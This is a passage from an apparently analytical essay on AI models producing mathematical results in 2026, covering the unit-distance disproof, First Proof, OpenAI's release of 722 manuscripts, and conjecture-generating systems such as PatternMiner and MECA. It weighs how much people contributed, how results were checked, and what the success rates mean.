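Alon and colleagues report that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then used Codex, an OpenAI programming assistant, to improve the exposition. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, says that the model, once trained and given the problem, solved it with no human intervention. The model found the proof autonomously, but people chose the problem, which Erdős had posed and OpenAI had included in the test.

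OpenAI didn't quote the prompt in its announcement. A request to disprove the conjecture would have given the model a valuable hint. Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, found that a significant majority of it went into trying to build a counterexample. He took this as evidence of some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a tendency to attempt constructions, but a prompt asking for a counterexample would also explain it. The announcement also omits how many Erdős problems the model tried. OpenAI measured how often its models solved this problem with different amounts of computing, but only after it had verified the first proof.

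#### Why people had missed it

Most mathematicians believed the conjecture. Gowers had thought about the problem a little but had never considered trying to disprove it. Melanie Matchett Wood, a number theorist at Harvard, thinks the experts behind the companion paper would have found a counterexample if they had met a month earlier to look for one and had spent as long on it as they spent on the model's proof. But without that proof, they would have had no particular reason to do so.

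A much smaller case from First Proof supports her. Sucharit Sarkar and his collaborators spent two or three hours trying to prove that a space had a certain property. When they looked for a counterexample instead, they found one immediately.

Belief in the conjecture was probably not the only obstacle. Jacob Tsimerman, also one of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample using number fields and failed. He considered letting the degree increase, but this often doesn't work and is hard to think through. One technical reason the idea was hard to find, according to Sawin, is that generalising Erdős's construction to any other fixed field of the right type gives essentially the same bound. Someone doing that calculation would see no sign that the choice of field matters, let alone that a sequence of fields would help. Wood also already knew the answer when making the estimate, and Tsimerman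 warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

According to Bloom, a person would have needed a lot of time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove the conjecture, a belief that other number fields could help, and enough class field theory to finish. Few people had all of these. In this case, the slow step seems to have been getting people with the right expertise to work in an unpopular direction.

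#### Checking and later use

Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check the argument, quickly convinced himself that it was correct. The proof's short length helped. Another of the nine, Victor Wang, thinks a longer argument would have been harder to verify because people would have been less willing to spend time on the details. Formal proofs followed within weeks. *Beyond the Library* (2026), a paper on autoformalisation, describes a 14,831-line Lean version that assumes two earlier results about class field towers, which people compared with the published sources.

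Others began to improve the exponent almost at once. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites a public discussion that opened the day after the announcement. In May, Bloom thought the construction showed that number theory was more relevant to such questions than people had suspected, but that some geometers might be disappointed by how little it revealed about geometry. By August he, Sawin and two colleagues had written *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*. That conjecture, also associated with Erdős, is roughly that a finite set of numbers must have either very many different sums or very many different products. OpenAI lists the paper among five that followed from the disproof. People evidently adapted the idea quickly, which is a better sign of its value than the age of the original problem.

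### Cycle double covers, the Jacobian conjecture and ten more results

The unit-distance result was a disproof, but models also produced proofs of general statements in 2026. One of these statements, the cycle double cover conjecture from the 1970s, is about graphs, which are sets of points joined by edges. A cycle double cover is a list of cycles that uses every edge exactly twice. For example, the six faces of a cube give one for its corners and edges, because every edge lies on two faces. The conjecture says that every finite graph has a cycle double cover unless it contains a bridge, which is an edge that can't belong to any cycle because removing it disconnects part of the graph.

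A 2026 manuscript proves the conjecture. *Beyond the Library* describes a 5,713-line Lean formalization of the whole argument, again with some earlier results taken as given.

The Jacobian conjecture turned out to be false in three dimensions. It concerns maps that use three polynomials to send each point (x, y, z) to another point. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere must have an inverse that is also made of polynomials. A counterexample consists of three polynomials with a constant, non-zero determinant that send two different points to the same place, which ordinary algebra software can check. A three-dimensional counterexample also works in every higher dimension, since one can add coordinates that stay unchanged, but it doesn't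 settle the two-dimensional case.

OpenAI's next announcement covered problems from several fields. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results by an internal version of Astra, including:

- new upper limits on how densely spheres can fill space in high dimensions
- a group that is not sofic, which means that finite permutations can't approximate it in a certain sense
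- a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, about when an algebra determines the group from which it was built
- the largest possible volume, in every dimension, of a convex shape whose centre of mass is its only interior grid point.

In the plane, the largest possible area in the last problem is 4.5, and the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) has that area.

OpenAI puts the cost of the tokens used to find all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, or about $200 each. This excludes the later work, in which people used the model to prepare the manuscripts and the model translated each argument into Lean. A formal proof leaves little doubt about correctness if the formal statement matches the original problem, but a mathematician still has to confirm that it does. When SiliconANGLE reported on the results on 2 August, none had been through peer review. Bloom called them "big news"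 and ranked them above the unit-distance result.

The ten were also selected from an undisclosed number of attempts. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests models on randomly sampled conjectures by human mathematicians, so that failures count too.

| Result | Who chose the problems | Help from people | Who checked | Solved and tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, 2024 | Olympiad organisers | Translation into Lean | Lean and mathematicians | 4 of 6 |
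| Olympiad, 2025 | Olympiad organisers | None during the test | Olympiad coordinators or former medallists | 5 of 6 |
| First Proof, round one (OpenAI) | Research mathematicians | Retries, feedback and selection | Informal discussion | At least 5 of 10, by OpenAI's estimate |
| First Proof, round two (best system) | Research mathematicians | None during the test | Two or three anonymous referees per answer | 6 of 10 |
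| First Proof, round three (best system) | Research mathematicians | None during the test | About 30 referees in total | 9 of 10 |
| Unit distances | Erdős, then OpenAI | Editing after the proof | Outside mathematicians, then Lean | 1 of an undisclosed number |
| Ten results | OpenAI, from open problems | Preparing the manuscripts | Lean | 10 of an undisclosed number |

### Counterexamples, constructions and proofs as evidence of insight

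Gowers at first thought that the model had proved the unit-distance conjecture, and he spent an evening wondering whether it might soon be all over for mathematicians. The next morning he learnt that the model had disproved it, and he felt relieved. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof would probably have needed a major new idea.

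This distinction works best for a counterexample that is a single finite object. Three polynomials can refute the Jacobian conjecture without explaining why it fails, and readers don't need to know how anyone found them. FunSearch's cap set of 512 vectors was similar until people read the program and found its symmetry. A construction that works for infinitely many sizes is better evidence of insight, because somebody or something had to find a rule. The unit-distance disproof uses such a construction. Nobody could have found it by testing point sets on a computer, because the sets are too large. Most of the work was proving that suitable number fields exist.

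A proof of a general statement must cover every case, but it may not provide insight. The later proofs of combinatorial invariance for short intervals relied on computers to check finitely many cases. Two systems in First Proof's second round solved the lattice problem correctly, but one referee said ChatGPT's answer followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

Gowers suggests measuring difficulty by the hints an expert would need. If the shortest sufficient hint has k bits, and finishing the proof then takes time t, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t. The first term is there because an expert without the hint could try all 2ᵏ possible hints, which is 1,024 for 10 bits and about a trillion for 40. For the unit-distance problem, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample. A later one, which Sawin supplied, is to try fields of increasing degree while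 keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that the whole list of hints would be fairly short. He thinks the list would be quite a bit longer for Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related Erdős conjecture, about how many different distances n points must have, because that proof needed several surprising ideas.

On this measure, a machine can get further than a person without having better ideas, because it can try more hints. Gowers says he is speculating, and nobody has calculated k for a real proof. But the measure gives a better comparison than the labels "counterexample" and "proof". It also makes the models' tendency to find counterexamples less important than it seemed in May. In October, OpenAI claimed to have solved 372 of the 4,000 problems it tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count only 78 counterexamples among those 372.

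### Do models only recombine known tools?

In February 2026 Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist and one of the First Proof organisers, said that he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing "a genuinely new idea and/or concept" (The Indian Express, *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, 2026). A common form of this objection is that models only combine tools people have already made.

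First Proof's second round provides some good evidence for this. Problem 2 was a variation on a theorem Richard Schwartz had published about paper Möbius bands. He said in advance that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own. All three correct solutions followed his paper, in places down to the labels in his diagrams, and two didn't cite it. Lauren Williams, another organiser, said the three unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*).

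The unit-distance proof also relies heavily on earlier work. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument to find special elements of number fields. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers with infinitely many split primes, and others had used class field towers to construct codes and sphere packings. Wood notes that the model's paper doesn't properly credit closely related work. This is more serious than the same omission by a person who might never have read that work, because the model is in some sense familiar with all of it.

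But most human proofs also combine known tools, and according to the companion paper, the model's combination is new in letting the degree of the field go to infinity in this problem. Specialists who knew the tools had not seen that they could be used this way. Shankar calls the idea original and ingenious. If recombination includes this, it covers much of what mathematicians regard as good work, and the word "only" is misleading.

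First Proof has examples that are harder to trace to a source. For the problem about stochastic equations, ProofCouncil proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the one in the human proof, by a route that the referees judged new. On problem 3, about weighted sums of random 0s and 1s, it missed the connection to a known conjecture that the human solution depends on, but it proved the inequality for a family of cases that appeared to be new. A system that only retrieved results from the literature would more likely have found the connection and missed the new cases.

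The objection is therefore too strong for problems that somebody has already stated precisely, but it may still be right about new concepts. Grigori Perelman could prove the Poincaré conjecture only after William Thurston had developed a new way of thinking about three-dimensional spaces and Richard Hamilton had invented a process for changing their shape. None of the results up to August 2026 required a model to build a theory on that scale. First Proof can't test whether a model could, because its problems come with their definitions. In June its organisers said they had no concrete proposals for testing whether AI systems can produce interesting conjectures, definitions or frameworks.

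## October 2026: a model's claimed proof of the conjecture studied in 2021

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. "Combinatorial invariance of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials", one of these manuscripts, contains a claimed proof of the Combinatorial Invariance Conjecture. Williamson and DeepMind had trained a graph network on the same problem in 2021. If the proof is correct, people and machines have now divided the work on this problem in two very different ways.

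### The release

The manuscripts form 372 families. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. The results came from an internal evaluation in which OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so nobody there needed a special interest in permutations to try this conjecture. The company had expanded its evaluations because its models scored too close to the maximum on existing mathematics benchmarks for those benchmarks to be informative.

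According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000 per result.

Other claims in the release concern far more famous problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis says the same with 1/2 in place of 7/8. None of the results settles a Millennium Prize Problem. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports that mathematicians' reactions ranged from excitement to alarm. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians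 about how to publish the results, but the group has not endorsed the findings.

About 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs soon after the release, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives 127 of the 372, or 34 per cent. OpenAI had promised to keep adding formal proofs, so the figures may come from different days.

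On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. The three had no Lean proofs, according to thezvi (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI had withdrawn or revised 2.4 per cent of the manuscripts, but the error rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the others, many of them over 100 pages long, anyone had read closely by then. thezvi argues that the model's own checking must be pretty good, since plenty of mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found many more by now. This argument is stronger for the Unique Games Conjecture than for combinatorial invariance, which has far fewer potential readers.

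### Why 372 out of 4,000 is not a success rate

Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3 per cent, but this isn't the rate at which the model solves open problems, partly because a family of results isn't a solved problem. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 and special cases for another 27 per cent. Even if every proof is correct, that makes about 234 full solutions, or 5.9 per cent of the 4,000.

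The true success rate could also be higher, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times. If the model had also solved a hypothetical 400 problems that the company considered too minor to publish, its success rate would be about 19 per cent. OpenAI hasn't said which problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell failures from unpublished successes.

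Any such rate also depends on the list of problems. Leech and colleagues contrast the result with a rate of 45 per cent from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse, since harder problems would also lower it.

The cost estimate has a similar gap, because the three-hour average covers only published results and leaves out the failures. If each of the 4,000 attempts took three hours, the total was 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per family. The cost per family would then rise from between $100 and $1,000 to between about $1,100 and $11,000, which is still cheap compared with a mathematician's annual salary.

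The number of attempts also affects how much a reader should trust a manuscript without a formal proof. If the model answered 335 of 4,000 problems correctly and OpenAI's checks caught 99 per cent of the wrong answers (invented figures), about 37 wrong answers would still be published, making up about one in ten of the 372 published results.

### One prompt and one agent

OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). If that is accurate, OpenAI's staff didn't steer the model towards promising strategies for those papers, though they sometimes had in the first round of First Proof. The company's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier had involved a large number of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing,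 according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

The Free Press Journal names two results that didn't follow the standard procedure: the theorem about the zeta function and a proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture. It doesn't mention combinatorial invariance among the exceptions.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks people should treat the single-agent claim "as unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. His doubt is about the model's autonomy. The proof could still be correct even if someone at OpenAI suggested the main idea.

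Leech and colleagues think the modest amount of computing used rules out swarms of 10,000 agents. But the estimate of that amount also comes from OpenAI, so it isn't independent evidence, and it is only an average. Engadget reports that the company didn't release figures for individual problems. A single result that took 300 hours would raise the average over 372 families by less than an hour.

The prompts would help to settle the question, but Leech and colleagues found them for only ten of the proofs. One line that thezvi quotes is an instruction to resolve the problem and present a full solution even if the problem is "open". It contains no mathematics, but it discourages the model from giving up. Asking for a proof would be a smaller hint here than asking for a disproof would have been in the unit-distance problem, because specialists already expected the Combinatorial Invariance Conjecture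 to be true. Mentioning hypercube decompositions would be a much bigger hint.

### How much the manuscript would settle

The conjecture covers all Coxeter groups, so a proof for permutations alone would settle only the case that the 2021 team studied. Caselli and Marietti mention the manuscript's claim, as do Esposito and colleagues, but none of them say which groups it covers or describe the argument.

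The range of groups the proof covers would indicate something about its method. A proof for every Coxeter group would need an idea other than hypercube decompositions, at least for intervals like one in the symmetry group of the icosahedron that has no such decomposition. Flipclasses, the sets of paths that Marietti and his co-authors study, wouldn't be enough either, because the claim that a flipclass's shape determines its number of increasing paths is false for groups of the icosahedral type, as Esposito and colleagues point out.

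If the manuscript has a Lean version, someone still has to check that its formal statement matches the conjecture. The formal statement could, for example, say that two intervals have the same polynomial whenever their graphs match and the matching edges also carry the same swaps. This would be true but nearly trivial, because the swaps show which paths are increasing. The real conjecture requires only the graphs to match. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper did not correspond to the paper's argument, although the mathematician who led the check thinks the Lean code does contain a solution.

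### Whether the 2021 pattern was needed

Blundell and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that every hypercube decomposition of an interval of permutations gives the right polynomial, but they couldn't complete the argument. If the claimed proof establishes this, then the graph network helped people find the right statement, and a different kind of model proved it.

The proof could instead follow a route that people developed later. In June 2026, Caselli and Marietti's work on special matchings reduced the conjecture for permutations to the claim that a particular algorithm always works. A model with access to their paper would have had a precise statement to prove. If the manuscript uses that reduction or flipclasses, the 2021 pattern contributed mainly by drawing people's attention to the problem.

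A proof that used neither would show that the pattern wasn't necessary and that most of the partial results from 2023 to 2026 weren't steps towards the answer, although they could still be useful for other purposes. Caselli and Marietti had nearly finished another paper on special matchings when OpenAI released the manuscripts. The Combinatorial Invariance Conjecture was their main motivation, but they believe their approach is interesting in its own right, whether or not the claimed proof is correct.

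The manuscript's references alone can't settle this. Models in First Proof sometimes followed a paper without citing it, and OpenAI has committed to better citations in future releases. Comparing the arguments would be more reliable, since a hypercube decomposition is recognisable under another name. But a model trained on these papers could have learnt something from them that doesn't appear in its proof. The cleanest test, which only OpenAI could run, would be to retrain the model without any paper on the subject from 2021 onwards and then pose the problem again.

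### Reception among specialists

People who work on closely related questions describe the manuscript's status differently. In October, Caselli and Marietti referred to "the eventual status of the claimed proof", so they regarded the matter as undecided. In November, Esposito and colleagues, who include Marietti, still wrote "claims to prove".

In *PatternMiner*, also published in November, Zeng, Hasan and colleagues (2026) treat the conjecture as resolved. Their system uses a language model to train small models and interpret them. It had proved restrictions on how combinatorial invariance could fail for intervals of length 13, the shortest length not covered by earlier proofs for permutations. They say OpenAI's resolution has since "subsumed" this result. If they are right, the manuscript must cover at least the case of permutations.

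Conceding that someone else has overtaken one's own theorem is a sign of sincerity, but neither description comes with a report that an expert has checked the proof line by line. Marietti has worked on the conjecture for two decades and has more reason than most to want to know whether the proof is correct. His more cautious wording is better until someone reports such a check or confirms that a Lean proof has the right statement.

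### What would remain open

The Flip Combinatorial Invariance Conjecture remains open even if the manuscript is correct. Combinatorial invariance requires only that two intervals with the same graph have the same total number of increasing paths of each length. The flip version, which concerns Weyl groups, requires the numbers to agree for each matching pair of flipclasses. For example, if two flipclasses contain 1 and 2 increasing paths in one interval, the matching ones could contain 2 and 1 in the other. Both totals would be 3, but the flip version would fail. A proof of the flip version would explain more because it would show which parts of the graph determine the total.

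Esposito and colleagues made progress on this stronger conjecture after the release. They draw a new graph in which each point is a path and each edge is a flip, labelled by where in the path the flip happens. Following only edges with two of the labels traces out a loop. For permutations, these loops contain four, six, eight or ten paths.

Each loop has a count, which is 1 for the three smaller sizes and 2 for a loop of ten. The main inequality is that the number of increasing paths in a flipclass is at most

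1 + the sum, over all loops, of (the loop's count − 1).

If there are no loops of ten, every term in the sum is zero, so there is at most one increasing path. Every flipclass has at least one, so there is exactly one. They also prove the converse, that a flipclass with exactly one increasing path has no loops of ten. In the interval from 012 to 210, the four three-step paths form a single loop of four, and exactly one of them is increasing, which is consistent with the theorem.

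Two publicly available models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, suggested the inequality without a proof, and the mathematicians proved it with help from a sketch the models had written for a weaker result. The models also suggested the statement and proof of a separate theorem, which gives a lower bound. As in 2021, people proved a result that a machine had helped them find, but this time the machine supplied the statement itself and not just a hint about where to look. Caselli and Marietti, by contrast, developed the mathematics in their October paper without any AI agent.

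### The same problem in 2021 and 2026

The table compares the 2021 project with the October manuscript, assuming that OpenAI's account of the single-agent procedure applies to it.

| Stage | 2021 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People took up a conjecture from the 1980s | People posed the same conjecture in an evaluation |
| Computing examples | Conventional software, on intervals that people selected | The model, if it used examples |
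| Finding a pattern | Graph network and attribution, with people interpreting the results | The model, unless it relied on patterns in earlier papers |
| Stating the conjecture | People stated a new one, about hypercube decompositions | Lusztig and Dyer had already done so |
| Testing it | Software, on about three million intervals and further samples | Unnecessary if the proof is complete |
| Proving it | People, for the decomposition that keeps 0 in place | The model, if the proof is correct |
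| Explaining it | People, for the proved case | Depends on what readers can learn from the proof |

The network used in 2021 could not write proofs, and its contribution ended before there was a conjecture. The 2026 model started from the combinatorial invariance conjecture, which was about forty years old, so it did not need to produce a new statement, although it may have found intermediate ones along the way. Neither project shows whether a machine would have thought of combinatorial invariance or considered it worth proving.

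From 2021 to September 2026, finding a proof was the slow step for people. If the manuscript is correct, a machine can do this step quickly. The model needed only the equivalent of a few hours of ChatGPT Pro if this problem took roughly the average amount of computing. But even a correct manuscript wouldn't show whether people were slow because the proof was hard to find or because few of them were looking for it.

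The release also includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which many specialists had made a sustained effort to prove, whereas only a handful of people were working on combinatorial invariance. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted by thezvi, writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, has worked towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he has known her. If this proof is also correct, the model can find proofs that people missed despite years of looking, and a lack of attention is probably not the only reason combinatorial invariance went unproved for so long.

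## 2025 and 2026: systems that propose their own conjectures

People posed almost all the problems that models solved from 2024 to 2026. Zeng and colleagues start from Terence Tao's idea that proofs, once scarce, are becoming abundant, and conclude that good conjectures will be scarce next. Choosing what to prove would then limit progress, unless machines can do that too.

### TxGraffiti: inequalities from a table of graphs

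Programs have proposed conjectures for decades. In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti suggested inequalities about graphs, and people later proved some of them. Randy Davila's TxGraffiti follows the same approach. *In Reverie Together* (Davila, Brimkov and Pepper, 2025) reviews a decade of work with it.

The system works from a table in which each row is a graph and each column is an invariant, such as the largest number of edges meeting at any one point. It looks for inequalities between columns that hold in every row. It uses optimisation to find tight ones, favours those whose two sides are equal in many graphs, and discards any that are weaker than a similar inequality. It doesn't try to prove the ones it keeps.

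One of TxGraffiti's successful conjectures relates two invariants. The independence number is the largest number of points with no edge between any two of them, and the matching number is the largest number of edges of which no two share a point. TxGraffiti conjectured that the independence number is never larger than the matching number when every point has the same non-zero number of edges, and people proved this. For five points in a ring, for example, both numbers are 2. The inequality can fail when points have different numbers of edges, since a star with three arms has an independence number of 3 and a matching number of 1.

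Davila and colleagues list nine conjectures that people went on to prove and four that were still open in 2025. The newest of the four, from 2023, concerns sets of edges that share no points and to which no further edge can be added without sharing one. The conjecture is that the number of edges in the smallest such set is at most the graph's harmonic index, which is the sum of 2/(a + b) over all edges, where a and b are the numbers of edges at each edge's two ends. For example, if four points are all joined to one another, each of the six edges contributes 2/6, so the harmonic index is 2, and the smallest set also has two edges. The inequality holds for all 335 connected graphs in the table, but there are more than 11 million connected graphs with ten points, so people's failed searches for a counterexample are probably better evidence.

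Over the ten years, mathematicians tested the conjectures, supplied counterexamples and helped set the program's criteria for relevance. Davila still thinks the whole cycle can, and eventually should, run without people. One agent would state conjectures, another would translate them into Lean and try to prove them, and a third would look for counterexamples. Davila argues that most of the past decade's work consisted of tasks that computers can increasingly do.

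The 2026 proofs strengthen that argument as it applies to proving and testing, but none of the three agents is assigned to decide which conjectures deserve attention. In the actual project, people chose the four open conjectures from hundreds, partly for their "structural appeal".

### PatternMiner: the procedure of 2021 without the mathematicians

In 2021 mathematicians chose the data, interpreted the attribution results and wrote the conjectures. Zeng and colleagues' system, PatternMiner, gives these jobs to a language-model agent. An investigation runs like this:

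1. A person supplies a broad objective, limits on time and computing, and some suggested reading.
2. The agent invents a prediction task related to the objective and computes examples with ordinary mathematical software.
3. It trains a small model on most of the examples. This can be anything from a rule with a single threshold to a transformer, the type of network behind language models.
4. It examines the trained model to find out which mathematical properties the predictions depend on.
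5. It states a conjecture and compares it with published results.
6. It searches for counterexamples. If it finds any, it narrows the conjecture or adds them to the training data, and it may change the task altogether.
7. It can attempt a proof at any point, and a separate review then looks for errors.

The team tried the system on five problems from a survey that the combinatorialist Richard Stanley published in 2000. Most of them concern nonnegative numbers that arise in algebra. When such numbers are whole, mathematicians suspect they count something. For example, the coefficient of xᵏ in (1 + x)ⁿ counts the ways to choose k things from n. Stanley asked what some less familiar numbers count.

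| Stanley's problem | Sessions | New results | Rediscovered results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schubert structure constants | 61 | A limit on one way of detecting zeros, and an inequality that settled two recent conjectures by other mathematicians | Two known conditions that involve zeros |
| Kronecker coefficients | 17 | None | Two known sets of bounds |
| Row sums of character tables | 33 | A formula and an algorithm for certain families | Formulas for hook partitions |
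| Kazhdan–Lusztig coefficients | 62 | Restrictions on a failure of combinatorial invariance at length 13, since overtaken | Invariance up to length 12 |
| Monomial immanants | 32 | Non-negative coefficients for a larger family of partitions | None |

The 205 sessions answered none of Stanley's questions in full. For the row sums, the agent found a way to calculate some of the numbers but did not find what they count. For the immanants, Stanley had asked whether certain coefficients are ever negative. Each coefficient belongs to a partition, which is a way of writing a whole number as a sum. Mathematicians already knew the answer for hooks, such as 4 + 1 + 1, in which every part after the first is 1. PatternMiner extended the answer to partitions such as 4 + 2 + 2 + 1, in which the later parts can be 1 or 2. Specialists publish partial results of this kind, and the agent chose most of the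 narrower questions itself.

The list of rediscoveries is also useful because it shows that somebody checked whether the results were new. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems for automated research, mainly in machine learning, and found that only 38 per cent reported any method for checking novelty.

#### Where people had to step in

The Schubert investigation came closest to the original aim of automating the 2021 procedure. In the plane, a flag is a line with a marked point on it. If the marked point must lie on two given lines and the flag's line must pass through a given point, exactly one flag fits. If the marked point must instead lie on three given lines, usually no flag fits, because three lines don't generally meet in one point. Schubert structure constants are counts like these in higher dimensions, and the agent looked for ways to tell when the count is zero.

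The study's first transformers led to a condition that was already in a 2003 paper. The study then set aside the zeros that this condition explains and trained transformers on harder ones. This led to a second known condition, which accounted for only 133 of the 45,000 remaining zeros.

Next the agent studied projection tests, which keep only some of a flag's dimensions and check whether the requirements already contradict one another. In the example with three lines, the test can keep the point and ignore the flag's line. The agent looked for zeros that the test detects only if it keeps many dimensions. It found some that needed five, then six, then seven, and kept collecting them.

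The researchers then told the agent to look for a construction that works for every size, which led to a theorem that no fixed number of dimensions is enough. Zeng and colleagues call this the one decisive point at which the agent needed redirection. It is also the step from a list of examples to a general statement, which the system is supposed to automate.

In the five investigations, the small models contributed less than the design suggests. The team used another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to sort the agents' moves into five kinds. Changing the question was the most common, with 17 instances, and turning a feature of a trained model into a conjecture, as the 2021 team did, was the least common, with 11. In the Kazhdan–Lusztig investigation, the two best simple rules were right for 30 of 33 cases, but both failed on the next pair. The theorem came from algebra. The agents also made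 mistakes that a graduate student might make. They used a published theorem without noticing a convention stated elsewhere in the paper, and they trained a classifier whose answer depended on the order of two permutations, although the true value does not.

#### Whether seeing inside the model helped

Zeng and colleagues tested the interpretation step separately. They had a transformer that chose two neighbouring values to swap in a permutation so that a certain Schubert structure constant would be positive. Two sessions of GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, each had an hour to write an explicit mathematical rule for making the same choice. Both sessions had the transformer's predictions, but only one also had measurements of its internal workings. These measurements showed how a prediction changed when a component's output on one example replaced its output on another.

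The researchers then applied both rules to 249 unseen pairs of examples. The rule written from predictions alone chose a valid swap for both members of 174 pairs, while the rule written with the internal measurements did so for 214. Both rules succeeded on 168 pairs, only the second on 46, and only the first on six.

The difference is large, but there was only one session of each kind. The better rule added a technique called descent cycling and a way of ranking the remaining swaps, and a second session without the measurements might have produced those too. The 249 pairs also come from only 22 families of related examples. If each family counts equally, the success rates are 70.8 and 80.3 per cent. The transformer was right for both members of 248 pairs, so even the better rule captured only part of what the transformer had learnt.

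A sparse autoencoder, another way of looking inside a model, gave no benefit. It rewrites a network's internal activity as a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each will have a meaning. The team compared 1,024 such features with 1,024 random combinations of the same activity. The best autoencoder feature ranked a zero constant above a non-zero one 98.54 per cent of the time, compared with 98.55 per cent for the best random combination.

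It is also unclear how much the whole workflow adds to an ordinary language model. Two newer OpenAI models each tried each of Stanley's problems once, for 15 minutes, without the workflow. They often found explicit formulas for special cases, while PatternMiner tended to find more general statements. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the workflow may improve a model's research taste, but they acknowledge that the comparison wasn't fair. PatternMiner had dozens of sessions on most problems and help from people, so the extra time alone could explain its more general results.

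### MECA: conjectures built around partial proofs

MECA starts from arguments, whereas PatternMiner mostly starts from examples. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who describe MECA in a paper of the same name, use "mechanism" to mean an argument that goes part of the way from a set of assumptions to a conclusion. For each mechanism, the system records what the argument requires, what it establishes and what is still missing.

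The example compares two optimisation methods that start from the same point and each take one step. The function that guides the first method has curvature of at least μ, and the curvatures of the two functions differ by at most ε. It follows by a short argument that the distance between the methods after the step is at most ε/μ times the length of the second method's step. If μ is 2, ε is 0.1 and the step has length 1, the distance is at most 0.05. But the curvature assumptions hold only within a certain region, so somebody still has to show that both methods stay inside it. MECA records this as a gap, which another mechanism may be able to fill.

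MECA revises the conjecture and its mechanisms together, while other agents check each argument. It accepts a conjecture only if the mechanisms establish a substantial part of it and leave one to three precise gaps. If they seem to prove everything, the statement goes to a separate check, because it may no longer be an open problem. These rules favor statements just beyond what the system can prove.

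The first evaluation tested whether MECA could recover known results. For each of 20 papers published after 2023, the team gave it anonymised notes on seven earlier papers. MECA could offer up to three conjectures, and an evaluator gave the one closest to the target paper a score out of 100. MECA averaged 69. A simpler system, which wrote a draft and then criticised and revised it five times, averaged 48. For the target paper's central claim, MECA scored 21 out of 30 and the simpler system scored 15.

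This is an improvement over the simpler system, but the test makes choosing a question easier than it is in practice. The researchers already knew the answer when they defined each task and chose its seven papers. They kept the target paper out of the notes, but the underlying language model may already have learnt about it in training.

In the other evaluation, MECA wrote 100 new conjectures, 92 from published papers and eight from broad open problems. QED, an automated prover, worked on each for up to five hours with only the statement as input. It proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unsettled. Long and colleagues attribute 44 of the unsettled cases to technical difficulty and ten to faults in the statement, such as missing assumptions.

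They count the refutations as successes too, because a statement has to be precise before anyone can refute it. That is a fair test of precision, but about a quarter of the conjectures that QED settled were false, and anyone who tries to prove a false conjecture loses time. A mathematician could also find many of the 35 true ones dull. Finding a proof, or failing to find one within five hours, doesn't show whether anyone wanted the answer.

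### HypothesiX: distance from famous conjectures

Das tried to measure something closer to a conjecture's importance. HypothesiX, which adds a reasoning layer to GPT-5, produced 78 conjectures about primes. When it was asked for an inequality between the counts of primes and twin primes, its answer included a new definition.

Choose a number Q that is a product of different primes, including 2 and 3, and sort the primes up to x by their remainder when divided by Q. If the smaller of two twin primes has remainder r, the larger has remainder r + 2, so the number of twin pairs of this kind can't be much larger than the smaller of those two groups. The function B_Q(x) adds up these smaller numbers for every r such that neither r nor r + 2 shares a factor with Q. For Q = 6 and x = 20, the only groups that matter are 5, 11, 17 and 7, 13, 19, so the total is 3. There are four twin pairs up to 20,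 because the method misses 3 and 5. HypothesiX conjectured that the number of pairs up to x is never more than

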